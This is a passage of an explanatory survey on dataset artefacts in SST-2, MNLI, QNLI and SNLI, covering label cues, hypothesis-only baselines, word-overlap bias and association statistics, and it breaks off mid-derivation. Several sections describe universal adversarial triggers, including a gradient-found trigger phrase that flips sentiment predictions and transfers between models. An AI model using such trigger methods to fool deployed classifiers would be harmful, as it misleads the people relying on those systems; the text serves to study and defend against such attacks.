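# Dataset artefacts in SST-2, MNLI and QNLI and the vulnerability of models trained on them

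## The three benchmarks and the attack

A dataset artefact is a pattern that predicts the label because of how people made the data, not because of anything in the task itself. For example, if the workers who wrote a set of false statements often used the word "not", a program trained on their sentences can spot many false statements by looking for "not", without comparing any statement with the facts. Researchers call such a learned rule a shortcut. It relies on simple features that predict the label in one dataset, and it fails where they no longer do. The feature itself, often a single word, is called a label cue. Label cues include artefacts, but also words that predict the label because of their meaning, as "dull" does for a bad film review.

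Artefacts inflate test scores and may also help attackers. In 2019, researchers showed that putting a few fixed words in front of almost any input could make a text classifier answer wrongly. For one dataset, they traced the effect to artefacts in the training data. Whether the attack works is a separate question from how far artefacts explain it, and for which datasets.

### Three tasks from GLUE

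Much of the evidence comes from the General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE), a set of nine English tasks that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) put together from existing datasets. In each task, a program judges one or two sentences, in most cases by choosing between two labels. Researchers run their program on the test items and upload its answers to a website for scoring.

SST-2 is the task of classifying a sentence from a film review as positive or negative. Its data come from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, for which Socher, Perelygin and colleagues collected labels in 2013 for 215,154 phrases in 11,855 sentences. One training item, labelled positive, begins "not everything in this ambitious comic escapade works" and goes on to call Coppola "a real filmmaker". Many other items in the copy on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing datasets and models, are much shorter, such as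 "low budget" (negative), "see this" (positive) and "taboo subject matter" (negative).

At least four in five of SST-2's 67,349 training items must be fragments, because the treebank they come from has fewer than 12,000 sentences, although Wang and colleagues describe SST-2 as using only sentence-level labels. *Interpreting Sentiment Composition with Latent Semantic Tree* (2023) gives the two usual sizes as 6,920 for whole sentences and 98,794 for all non-neutral phrases, and GLUE's file falls between them. A Stanford course handout notes that the development and test sets contain only full sentences. This difference probably affects what a model learns, because a single word nearly determines the label of a two-word item.

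MNLI, the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus, tests natural language inference (NLI), in which a program reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, took premises from ten sources of spoken and written English, including telephone calls, travel guides and government documents, and had crowdworkers write three hypotheses for each, one per label. For example, the hypothesis "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later" is labelled a contradiction of the premise "Met my first girlfriend that way", which comes from a conversation.

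In QNLI, a model must decide whether a sentence from Wikipedia contains the answer to a question. Wang and colleagues made the dataset from the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), a collection of questions that annotators wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs, and selected question-sentence pairs so that the two labels were equally common. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reprints a pair that shows why the task can be awkward. The question is "What was the population of the Dutch Republic before this emigration?" and the sentence ends "the entire population of the Dutch Republic amounted to ca." The figure is missing, so the sentence does not contain the answer, although it shares many words with the question.

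### SNLI, the predecessor outside GLUE

The literature on artefacts also often discusses a fourth dataset, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which is not part of GLUE. For *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) showed workers the caption of a photograph and asked them to write one hypothesis per label. Given "A soccer game with multiple males playing", one worker wrote "Some men are playing a sport" as the entailment.

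MNLI follows SNLI's format and collection method, and Wang and colleagues recommend SNLI as extra training data for MNLI, so a model built for GLUE may have learned from both. SNLI was also the only inference dataset in the experiments that first linked universal triggers to artefacts. But the two datasets differ enough that a finding about SNLI models needs a fresh test before anyone applies it to MNLI. SNLI's premises average 14.1 words and describe visible scenes, while MNLI's average 22.3 words and are much more varied. Williams and colleagues trained ESIM, a neural network that was close to the best of its day, on each corpus separately. On SNLI's test set, the SNLI-trained version scored 86.7% and the MNLI-trained version scored 60.7%.

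The sizes below for the GLUE tasks follow Wang, Xu and colleagues, and those for SNLI follow Bowman and colleagues.

| Dataset | Input | Training items | Development items by label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | film-review sentence or phrase | 67,349 | 444 positive, 428 negative |
| MNLI | premise and hypothesis | 392,702 | 6,942 entailment, 6,252 neutral, 6,453 contradiction |
| QNLI | question and sentence | 104,743 | 2,702 yes, 2,761 no |
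| SNLI | caption and hypothesis | 550,152 | 10,000 in all, close to a third for each label |

A program that always gave the most common label would score about 51% on the development sets of SST-2 and QNLI and 35% on MNLI's. Even class sizes prevent a model from scoring well this way, but individual words can still correlate with labels. For example, a dataset can have as many contradictions as entailments and still have nearly all its uses of "nobody" in the contradictions.

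### Fine-tuning, and testing on more of the same

Most of the models that researchers now attack on these tasks are fine-tuned encoders, which learn in two stages. In pre-training, a network such as BERT learns to fill in masked words in a large body of unlabelled text. In fine-tuning, researchers add a small output layer with one score per label and continue training on the labelled items of a single task. For an item $x$ with correct label $y$, fine-tuning adjusts the network's weights to reduce the penalty $-\log p(y \mid x)$. The penalty approaches zero as the model's probability for $y$ approaches one, regardless of how the model arrives at that probability.

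The second stage is short. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) uses a standard recipe of three passes over the training data, with batches of 32 items and a learning rate of 0.00002. RoBERTa-base, a widely used successor to BERT, reaches 87.8% on MNLI with this recipe.

That figure comes from items that the model did not see in training but that were produced with the same instructions and from the same kinds of source text. For SNLI, Bowman and colleagues made sure that no photograph caption appears in more than one of the training, development and test sets. Such a split can expose a model that has merely memorised its training items, but not one that relies on a shortcut.

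Suppose 10% of hypotheses contain "never", and 80% of those are contradictions. If the test items come from the same process as the training items, the proportions will be about the same. A model that answers "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "never" will then be right on about 80% of these items in both training and testing. A second model that compares the two sentences but gets one item in five wrong will have the same score. To tell the two models apart, a researcher needs items where the cue predicts the wrong label, such as entailments with "never" in the hypothesis.

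MNLI includes a partial remedy. As *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (2017) explains, only five of its ten genres have training data, so researchers can test on "matched" items from those five and "mismatched" items from the others. ESIM scored 72.3% on matched items and 72.1% on mismatched ones. The model may have learned something general about inference, or it may have relied on cues in how the hypotheses were written, which would carry over to the mismatched items because crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses for all ten genres under much the same instructions.

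In *Adversarial GLUE*, a version of five GLUE tasks with altered or specially written items, Wang, Xu and colleagues report that BERT-large scores 93.2% on SST-2's ordinary development set but 33.0% on the adversarial test set. The gap overstates how fragile the model is on arbitrary text, because the team kept a machine-made alteration only if all three of their reference models, which were BERT and RoBERTa models, misclassified the result. Typos and paraphrases can also cause errors for reasons other than artefacts, so the gap does not show that artefacts are to blame.

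GLUE's tasks are still used in 2026, largely as familiar material for studying methods and models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran eight large language models and several fine-tuned encoders on them to find out why accuracy often stays high when all nouns are removed. The best of the language models score about as well as RoBERTa on intact MNLI items. *Layer-Aware Influence for Online Data Valuation Estimation* (2025) uses SST-2 and QNLI to test a way of estimating the value of each training item, and *EmbBERT* (2025) uses GLUE to compare models that fit into two megabytes of memory. *Lost in Inference* (2024) re-examines SNLI and MNLI as tests for large language models.

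### Attacks on one input and on any input

An adversarial attack changes an input so that a model misclassifies it, ideally while a human reader would still give the original label. Most attacks work on one input at a time. In an example from Wang, Xu and colleagues, an SST-2 item praises a film whose "primitive force" seems to "bubble up" from the combatants' memory, and changing "bubble" to "bybble" switches the prediction from positive to negative. The program that makes such edits looks for the words that most affect the model's prediction on a given sentence and tries misspellings of them, and it has to repeat this search for each new review.

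An input-agnostic attack makes one fixed change that is meant to work on any input. The form that matters most for artefacts is the universal trigger, a short sequence of words that the attacker adds to every input. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) uses the model's gradients to search for the words that work best on average over many inputs.

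The trigger for changing the model's predictions from positive to negative was "zoning tapping fiennes". The model correctly classified a review beginning "Visually imaginative, thematically instructive and thoroughly delightful" as positive, but classified it as negative when those three words were added to the front. Across all positive test reviews, the trigger reduced accuracy from 86.2% to 29.1%. The model was a Bi-LSTM, an older kind of network than BERT, trained on the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The search for triggers excluded a list of sentiment words, because putting "amazing" in front of a bad review might change its meaning.

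Once somebody has found a trigger, using it takes almost no effort. The attacker needs no access to the model at the moment of attack, and can pass the trigger on to people who know nothing about machine learning. Wallace and colleagues also found that triggers often carry over to other models for the same task, so an attacker can find a trigger on their own model and use it against someone else's.

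The same property makes triggers useful for studying models. A typo that flips a model's prediction for one review may reveal little beyond that review, which was perhaps already close to the border between the two labels. Words that flip predictions for hundreds of unrelated reviews must exploit something the model does in general, so researchers look at a model's triggers to find out whether it relies on label cues.

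There are two common ways to measure success. One is the fall in accuracy, as in the example above. The other is the fooling rate, the share of inputs whose predicted label changes when the trigger is added. Tsymboi, Malaev and colleagues (2023), in *Layerwise universal adversarial attack on NLP models*, write it for $N$ inputs $x_i$, a model $f$ and a trigger $t$ placed in front of the text, in effect, as

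$$FR = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i) \neq f(t \oplus x_i)\right],$$

where the bracket counts one if the two predictions differ and zero if they agree. The fooling rate needs no correct labels, and it counts a change from wrong to right as well as one from right to wrong. A fooling rate of 40% is therefore not the same thing as a loss of 40 points of accuracy.

### Two forms of the causal claim

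To explain their results on SNLI, Wallace and colleagues ranked the words in its hypotheses by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often a word occurs with a label than it would by chance. Their trigger words ranked near the top, and top-ranked words taken straight from the dataset also worked as triggers. They concluded that SNLI models are vulnerable to triggers because the models are so sensitive to the artefacts. Tsymboi and colleagues followed up this idea with BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT models fine-tuned on GLUE tasks, and also reported high PMI ranks for the words in their triggers.

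The weak form of the explanation is that triggers resemble artefacts, meaning that the words that fool the model are ones that became associated with a label when the dataset was made. Researchers can test this by comparing a list of trigger words with a list of artefact words. The strong form is that triggers would fail without the artefacts. Testing this requires changing the training data, retraining the model and searching for triggers again, because a different trigger might work even if the old one no longer does.

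The weak form can be true even if the strong form is false. A search for the most effective words will find strong label cues if there are any. If those cues are removed, the search may find other words that the model handles badly, such as rare ones, and work nearly as well. A high PMI rank also doesn't prove that a word is an artefact, because "dull" would rank high among negative reviews even in a dataset without artefacts. This is a bigger problem for SST-2, where single words are often real evidence for the correct label, than for the inference tasks, where a word in the hypothesis should say little about the label without the premise.

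Wallace and colleagues themselves found a case that the explanation does not fully cover. They built triggers for models that answer SQuAD's questions, then assembled new ones from high-PMI words. Even the best of the new triggers did only slightly better than inserting the target answer alone, so simple associations between words and question types could not account for the whole effect. SQuAD models pick out a stretch of text instead of choosing a label, so the result does not refute the strong form for SST-2, MNLI or QNLI, but it does mean that simple word cues do not always explain universal triggers.

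The strong form can also be partly true. If a newly found trigger changed half of a model's answers before researchers cleaned the data and a fifth afterwards, the artefacts would explain some of the model's susceptibility, and something else would have to explain the rest.

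## Where the label cues in MNLI and QNLI come from

MNLI and QNLI got their label cues in different ways. For each premise in MNLI, crowdworkers wrote one hypothesis to fit each label, so the label influenced the wording. QNLI's makers used a program to pair existing questions with existing sentences. Any artefacts in QNLI must come from how people wrote the questions or how the program chose the pairs. Researchers have studied the writing task in detail, mostly on SNLI, but they have studied the pairing much less.

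### One premise, three hypotheses

Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, reprint the instructions given to SNLI's workers. Workers saw the caption of a photograph but not the photograph itself. They wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photograph (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction). For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors" (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction). MNLI's workers followed the same three criteria.

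A worker can do this with very little thought by keeping most of the premise and making one standard change for each label, rather than starting afresh with every caption. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) shows such changes in a set of SNLI hypotheses for the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock".

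For the entailment, the worker left out the sex of the woman and the two men and what they are doing: "There are at least three people on a loading dock." For the neutral hypothesis, the worker added a plausible purpose that the caption does not mention: "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family." For the contradiction, the worker used a negation: "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." All three labels are correct. An artefact arises only when many workers make the same changes, because "at least" then becomes more common in entailments and "not" in contradictions.

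Gururangan and colleagues ranked the words of SNLI and MNLI by their PMI with each label. The top words for entailment in SNLI include "outdoors", "instrument" and "animal", general terms that probably replaced more exact ones such as "beach", "guitar" and "dog". In MNLI they include "some", "something" and "various". Neutral hypotheses tend to contain modifiers such as "tall" and "sad", superlatives such as "favorite", and "because", which introduces a reason that the premise does not give. Contradictions often contain "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", but in SNLI "sleeping" and "cat" also point to contradiction. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, suggest that "sleeping" does so because many SNLI captions describe an activity, and a worker can contradict almost any activity by writing that the person is asleep. "Cat"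 probably comes from the many photographs of dogs.

The example in the instructions may have strengthened these cues. It contains both "animals" and "outdoors", it leaves out the number of dogs, and its neutral caption adds a purpose, "to catch a stick". Gururangan and colleagues think it primed the workers. The cues closely match the example, but workers who describe photographs in general terms might have written "outdoors" anyway. Giving new workers the same captions with a different example would test this.

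No single word gives away the label of many examples. The five words most strongly associated with contradiction in MNLI each occur in 0.1% to 7.6% of contradictions, and in SNLI the highest figure is 3.2%. Workers used many different tricks, so a classifier has to combine many weak cues to predict labels well. Hypothesis length is one such cue. In SNLI, 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven tokens (words or punctuation marks) or fewer, while the median neutral hypothesis has nine. About half of the hypotheses with twelve or more tokens are neutral. Length also predicts the label in MNLI, but less well.

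### Guessing the label without the premise

A hypothesis-only classifier measures the combined effect of these cues. The sentence about the woman's family is neutral for the caption above, but it would be an entailment if the premise included her reason for selling the sticks. A program that sees only the hypothesis should therefore do little better than one that always gives the most common label.

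Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple classifier that counts single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Poliak and colleagues adapted InferSent, a neural network that reads the words in order. Both teams trained and tested their classifiers on hypotheses alone. The table gives the accuracies, and the last column gives the score for always choosing the most common label. Poliak and colleagues tested on MNLI's development sets because the test labels were not public.

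| Dataset | fastText | InferSent | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 67.0% | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MNLI, matched | 53.9% | 55.5% | 35.4% |
| MNLI, mismatched | 52.3% | 55.2% | 35.2% |

Gururangan and colleagues conclude that artefacts are enough to classify two thirds of SNLI and more than half of MNLI. This overstates the effect, because some of those correct answers would also come from guessing. Suppose that the cues settle the label for a share $k$ of the items, and that on the rest the classifier does no better than the baseline accuracy $b$. Its overall accuracy is then $a = k + (1-k)b$, which gives

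$$k = \frac{a-b}{1-b}.$$

With the fastText figures, $k$ is about 50% for SNLI and 29% for matched MNLI. The calculation is rough, since most cues make a label more likely without determining it, but it shows the difference between the two datasets better. MNLI has the same kind of problem as SNLI, to a lesser degree.

Poliak and colleagues ran their classifier on ten NLI datasets to see whether it matters how a dataset was built. SNLI and MNLI are the only two in which people wrote hypotheses to fit given labels, and they show the largest gains relative to the baseline of always choosing the most common label. In five others, people only judged pairs that a program had put together. On the test sets of three of these, the classifier gained nothing over the baseline, and on the other two it gained five to seven points. This fits the idea that writing for a label creates the cues. However,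 the datasets also differ in size, subject and number of labels, and Poliak and colleagues see no general trend by method.

The remaining three datasets, like QNLI, were converted from data for other tasks, and they show that cues can appear even when nobody writes a hypothesis for a label. On SPR, the classifier beat the baseline by 21 points. Some of that margin comes from world knowledge, since no premise is needed to tell that experts are sentient and a campaign is not. In FN+, an automatic procedure produced false hypotheses by replacing a word with an unsuitable one. This often made the sentence ungrammatical, which is an artefact in the strict sense. Poliak and colleagues read 50 hypotheses that the classifier had correctly marked as not entailed and 50 that it had correctly marked as entailed. Only 20% of the first group were grammatical, compared with 88% of the second.

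SNLI and MNLI share some label cues, but not all. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, trained a hypothesis-only network on SNLI and tested it on SNLI and other datasets. They measured AUC, the probability that the network scores a label higher for a random item with that label than for a random item without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The network reached 0.85 on SNLI and 0.63 on matched MNLI. A network trained on MNLI reached 0.73 on matched MNLI and 0.65 on SNLI. A word that predicts the label in SNLI may therefore not predict it in MNLI.

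On JOCI, a dataset with machine-made hypotheses, the SNLI network scored 0.51 and the MNLI network 0.46. The cues that the MNLI network had learned from the writing of MNLI's workers were slightly misleading there. Wang and colleagues found something similar for GLUE's diagnostic set, 1,100 pairs that experts made by editing existing sentences, with each sentence used once as premise and once as hypothesis. They tested two fastText classifiers on it, one trained on SNLI's hypotheses and the other on MNLI's. These scored 32.7% and 36.4% respectively, close to chance. The diagnostic set might still have cues of its own that the classifiers could not have learned from SNLI or MNLI.

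As a first check of whether ordinary NLI models use these cues, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test items into "easy" ones, which fastText had classified correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" ones, which it had not. They then trained three models that read both sentences. One of them, ESIM, scored 92.6% on SNLI's easy items and 71.3% on the hard ones. On matched MNLI, it scored 86.2% and 59.3%. The gaps suggest that ESIM relies on the same cues, though the hard items may also be harder for other reasons, such as unusual vocabulary or doubtful labels.

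### Why shared words suggest entailment

A hypothesis-only classifier cannot detect cues that depend on both sentences. The best known of these is overlap, which Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, define as the share of words in the hypothesis $h$ that also occur in the premise $p$:

$$\text{overlap}(p,h) = \frac{|h \cap p|}{|h|}.$$

The measure ignores word order and how often a word occurs. In one SNLI example, the premise is "The young lady is giving the old man a hug" and the hypothesis is "The young man is giving the old man a hug". Every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, so the overlap is 1, yet the premise does not entail the hypothesis. Conversely, "A couple sits in the grass" entails "People are outside" with an overlap of 0.

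Word overlap predicts entailment because the quickest way to write a true hypothesis is to delete something from the premise. For example, "a little kid in blue is sledding down a snowy hill" entails "a little kid in blue is sledding". To write a neutral or false hypothesis, a worker nearly always has to add something new, such as a purpose, an object or the word "not". Gururangan and colleagues found that the premise contains every word of the hypothesis for 8.8% of SNLI's entailments but only 0.2% of its other items, with similar trends in MNLI. Since the three labels are about equally common, roughly 96% of the SNLI pairs with full overlap must be entailments, but such pairs make up only about 3% of the dataset.

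A model that learns this pattern has an overlap bias, meaning that it tends to predict entailment when the sentences share many words. Rajaee and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and tested it on SNLI items grouped by overlap, with neutral and contradiction merged into one non-entailment class. At full overlap, the model correctly classified 99.7% of entailments but only 13.3% of non-entailments. When overlap was between 0.8 and 1, it got 92.9% and 83.0% right, so the bias is extreme only when every word matches. The bias reverses at low overlap. When overlap was above 0 but below 0.2, the model correctly classified 55.5% of entailments and 96.7% of non-entailments. Workers who replaced "dogs" with "animals" produced entailments with few shared words, but evidently not enough of them to offset the pattern.

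Rajaee and colleagues also checked whether the bias was already there after pre-training. They gave BERT NLI items as sentences with a gap to fill with "yes", "maybe" or "no". On HANS, a test set whose hypotheses use only words from the premise, the model got 57.5% of entailments and 53.1% of non-entailments right before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 128 examples, the figures were 99.9% and 0.1%. The bias appears to come from fine-tuning, but BERT's accuracy on MNLI before fine-tuning was only 42.0%, and a bias is hard to detect in a model that can barely do the task.

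The imbalance in overlap may not be the whole cause. When the team chose training examples so that every level of overlap was equally common for each label, the bias usually became weaker but did not go away. With 512 examples, BERT got only 15.8% of HANS's non-entailments right, compared with 0.1% without this balancing. The results varied widely between runs.

### How QNLI's pairs came about

Wang and colleagues built QNLI from SQuAD's questions by pairing each one with every sentence of the paragraph that contains its answer, and discarding the pairs with few words in common. They then measured how similar each sentence was to the question by averaging the word vectors (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words) in each text and comparing the averages. They kept all the cases in which the most similar sentence did not contain the answer, and an equal number in which it did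 but another sentence came a close second.

This procedure weakens overlap as a cue. In the original paragraphs, a program could often find the answer by picking the sentence most like the question. In QNLI, if the selected pair always contains that sentence, as the description suggests, this method no longer separates the labels. Wang and colleagues say that their conversion removes the assumption "that lexical overlap is a reliable cue". However, exact overlap could still differ somewhat between the labels, because averaged vectors measure general similarity rather than exact word matches, and only the positive cases had to have a close rival.

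The selection also leaves other possible cues alone:

- **Question type.** A question that begins with "when" or "how many" needs a date or a number. A model could learn to answer "yes" whenever the sentence contains one, without checking whether it is the right one.
- **The sentence by itself.** Annotators may have preferred to ask about sentences full of names, dates and figures. If so, a year in the sentence would make "yes" more likely whatever the question was.

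Only the second cue would clearly be an artefact. The first is partly real evidence, because a sentence that answers "how many" nearly always contains a number, and it becomes a shortcut only when the model uses nothing else. Both cues are conjectures based on how the dataset was made. GLUE's baselines offer weak evidence that individual words provide much of the information needed for QNLI. A classifier that receives only averaged word vectors for the two texts scored 72.1% on QNLI, against 75.7% for a BiLSTM, which takes word order into account. On matched MNLI, the figures were 56.0% and 70.3%. But Wang and colleagues trained the BiLSTM on each task and kept the word vectors fixed, so word order is not the only difference.

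The conversion has produced at least one definite artefact. According to a footnote in the GLUE paper, an earlier release of QNLI let models solve an easier task than the intended one, so Wang and colleagues replaced it. Scores on the old release therefore can't be compared with later ones.

Researchers have studied QNLI's cues far less than those of SNLI and MNLI. Neither Gururangan and colleagues nor Poliak and colleagues included QNLI, and the PMI ranks that Tsymboi and colleagues report cover only words from their triggers. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) tested AFLite, a program for filtering datasets, on QNLI and other benchmarks. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data, using features from a larger model, and measures how often they label each held-out item correctly. It then deletes the most predictable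 items and repeats the process. Le Bras and colleagues report that accuracy fell significantly on every benchmark they filtered, including QNLI.

This shows that simple classifiers can get many QNLI items right, but it doesn't explain why. An item can be predictable because it contains an artefact or because it is genuinely easy, and AFLite deletes both kinds. Accuracy will also inevitably fall somewhat when the test items go through the same filter. QNLI so far has no account of its cues as detailed as the one for SNLI, which covers words such as "nobody", "outdoors" and "sleeping".

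### Datasets written by language models

Language models can now write NLI data in place of crowdworkers. Proebsting and Poliak gave SNLI's original instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and had each write hypotheses for about a third of the training captions. They fine-tuned BERT on the hypotheses alone. It scored 96% on GPT-4's data, 91% on Llama 2's and 86% on Mistral's, compared with 72% on the human-written hypotheses for the same captions. The models' data therefore had stronger label cues than the crowdworkers' data.

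The models used much the same strategies as people, but with less variety. "Swimming in a pool" occurs in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth of them, and "sitting on a bench" is about as common in Mistral's data. A BERT classifier trained on human hypotheses did better on GPT-4's hypotheses (88%) than on other human ones (72%). Several of the most predictive words also appear in the example given in the instructions, including "outdoors" for GPT-4 and "couch" for Mistral, which makes the suspicion about SNLI's workers more plausible. Poor labels do not explain the result for GPT-4, because Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of its labels in a sample and with 92.7% of SNLI's. However, they used one fixed prompt and did not filter the output.

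*SEA-NLI* (Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) tried to prevent such label cues. The dataset has 2,160 items on the cultures of eight Southeast Asian countries, written by GPT-5.2 and checked by native speakers. The prompt banned simple negation in contradictions, "might" and "possibly" in neutral hypotheses, and high overlap in entailments. It also limited differences in length. The team then tested a word-counting classifier and a fine-tuned encoder on the candidate items, and had GPT-5.2 rewrite every item that either model got right. Only about 2% of the candidates passed the first round. Items that passed without rewriting form the "normal" set, and rewritten items form the "hard" set.

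Overlap still differs between the labels, averaging 0.41 for entailments, 0.34 for contradictions and 0.30 for neutral hypotheses. Chomphooyod and colleagues tested a rule that assigns the three labels in that order, from the highest overlap to the lowest. They scored it by F1, which combines how many of a label's items a method finds with how often it is right when it gives that label. Random guessing would score about 33. The rule scored 57.0 on unfiltered data, 54.1 on the normal set and 39.7 on the hard set, so the first round of filtering lowered the score only slightly.

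A similar rule, which marked the longest hypotheses as entailments, scored 51.0 on unfiltered data, 39.0 on the normal set and 54.0 on the hard set. Chomphooyod and colleagues attribute this to a surplus of entailments in the hard set. They nevertheless write that they found no patterns that would give models a shortcut, which is hard to reconcile with their own figures.

They also report hypothesis-only scores between 21 and 29 and take these as a sign that the data are robust against simple artefacts. But they only prompted two existing language models and did not train a classifier. A model that was not trained on SEA-NLI's labels cannot have learned which words go with them, so its score would probably be low even if the hypotheses contained many cues. The 2018 tests on SNLI and MNLI found cues by training classifiers on hundreds of thousands of labelled hypotheses, and SEA-NLI is too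 small for a test on that scale.

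## How label cues are measured, and which are spurious in SST-2

The lists of label cues in SNLI and MNLI come from ranking words by PMI. This finds "nobody" and "sleeping", but misses weaker cues in common words and can rank a rare word highly because of a few chance occurrences. Other scores take frequency into account, but no score based on counts can distinguish a genuine sentiment word such as "amazing" from an accidental cue such as "Spielberg", which is the main difficulty with SST-2.

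### PMI, LMI and the z-statistic

The formula for the PMI of a word $x$ and a label $y$ is

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,y)=\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}=\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}.$$

A PMI of zero means that the label is equally common with and without the word. If all labels are equally common, $p(y)$ is a constant, and PMI ranks words by $p(y \mid x)$, the share of a word's occurrences that come with the label. A word that occurs only once in the dataset then gets the highest possible score for its label. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) note that earlier researchers avoided this problem with arbitrary frequency cutoffs.

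Local mutual information (LMI) multiplies PMI by the frequency of the pair:

$$\mathrm{LMI}(x,y)=p(x,y)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}.$$

*Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection* (Xu, Broda and colleagues, 2022) compared LMI and PMI on clauses from online terms of service, about nine in ten of which were fair. The model was a version of BERT for legal text, trained to classify clauses as fair or unfair. The team chose LMI to avoid picking very rare words. Inserting the eight words with the highest LMI for "fair" into unfair clauses lowered the model's accuracy on those clauses from 80% to about 60%, while inserting the eight words with the highest PMI lowered it only to about 76%. This is a single dataset, but the result makes sense, because a model has more opportunity to learn a cue that appears often in its training data.

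Gardner and colleagues use a z-statistic instead. It measures how far a word's label share departs from chance, in units of the standard error:

$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of times the word occurs, $\hat p$ is the share of those occurrences with the label, and $p_0$ is the share expected if the word were unrelated to the label. For SNLI, $p_0$ is 1/3.

The table compares the scores for three invented words in a dataset with three equally common labels. It uses natural logarithms and multiplies LMI by the total number of words in the dataset, which does not affect the ranking.

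| Occurrences | Share with one label | PMI | LMI (scaled) | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.99 | 8.9 | 3.8 |
| 2,000 | 40% | 0.18 | 146 | 6.3 |
| 100,000 | 33.4% | 0.002 | 67 | 0.4 |

For the word with 10 occurrences, the share is 0.567 above chance and the standard error is 0.149, so $z$ is 3.8. For the word with 2,000 occurrences, the share is only 0.067 above chance, but the standard error is 0.0105, so $z$ is 6.3. PMI ranks the rare word far higher, while LMI and $z$ both rank the common word higher, for which the evidence is stronger.

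LMI also has a weakness, in that it ranks the word with 100,000 occurrences above the one with 10, even though the more frequent word's share of 33.4% is well within what chance would produce. For a fixed small departure from chance, LMI grows in proportion to $n$, whereas $z$ grows only with $\sqrt n$. LMI is therefore useful for finding words that affect many items, but it provides no threshold for deciding whether an association is real.

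### Testing 28,000 words at once

Gardner and colleagues computed $z$ for each of the roughly 28,000 different words in SNLI. A word with no real link to a label has a 1% chance of exceeding an ordinary threshold of 2.33, so this threshold would falsely flag about 280 words even in a dataset without any cues.

The team used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests. Each word must then pass at a level of 0.01/28,000, or about 0.00000036, which corresponds to a $z$ of about 5. This limits the chance that even one uninformative word passes to at most 1%. In the table above, the word with 2,000 occurrences passes and the word with 10 does not.

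The threshold can also be written as the label share a word needs to pass. This share is about 57% for a word with 100 occurrences, 38.6% for one with 2,000, and 34.1% for one with 100,000. A word with only 10 occurrences cannot pass, even if all 10 have the same label.

For rare words, the z-statistic is also inaccurate. It treats the number of occurrences with a given label as if it followed a normal curve, which is a good approximation only for large $n$. A word with 10 occurrences and no link to the labels has a given label 3.3 times on average. The count can fall at most 3.3 below that average but can rise 6.7 above it, so its distribution is lopsided, while the normal curve is symmetrical. The exact probability of nine or more occurrences with the label is

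$$10\left(\tfrac13\right)^9\left(\tfrac23\right)+\left(\tfrac13\right)^{10}=\frac{21}{59{,}049}\approx 0.00036,$$

about five times the 0.00007 that the normal curve gives for a $z$ of 3.8. If all 28,000 words occurred ten times each, about ten of them would reach this count by chance, where the normal curve predicts two. The strict threshold removes most such cases, but not all. A word that occurs 13 times, always with the same label, passes the z-test and would narrowly fail an exact one.

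Both the z-test and the exact test assume that occurrences are independent. Gardner and colleagues count a word twice if it appears twice in an item, which breaks the assumption slightly. The problem is much larger in SST-2 because most training items are fragments of the same few thousand sentences. If ten fragments containing "Spielberg" come from one sentence, and nearly all of them are labelled positive, the test counts them as ten separate pieces of evidence even though they reflect one reviewer's opinion. Z-statistics computed from SST-2's training file therefore tend to overstate the evidence, especially for rare words.

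On SNLI, Gardner and colleagues found many more cues than a PMI ranking would suggest. The two words with the highest $z$ for the neutral label are "for" and "to", while "there" ranks first for entailment and "near" fifth. These words would not stand out by PMI because their label shares are only slightly above a third. They fit the crowdworkers' habits of adding a purpose to neutral hypotheses and beginning entailments with "There are". Gardner and colleagues also report that fine-tuned models are more likely to predict the matching label when the input contains such words.

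### Why more data does not remove a bias

Gardner and colleagues explain these departures from chance with a simple two-label model. A worker draws items from an unbiased source, where a share $f$ of the items contain a word $x$, and $x$ occurs equally often with positive and negative labels. If an item contains $x$ and is negative, the worker rejects it with probability $r$ and draws again. The worker keeps all other items.

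Let $p(y,x)$ be the probability that the item the worker finally keeps is positive and contains $x$. The worker can draw such an item straight away, with probability $f/2$, or can draw a negative item with $x$, reject it and start again. Therefore

$$p(y,x)=\frac f2+\frac{fr}{2}\,p(y,x),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p(y,x)=\frac{f}{2-fr}.$$

The probability that the kept item contains $x$, whatever its label, follows in the same way:

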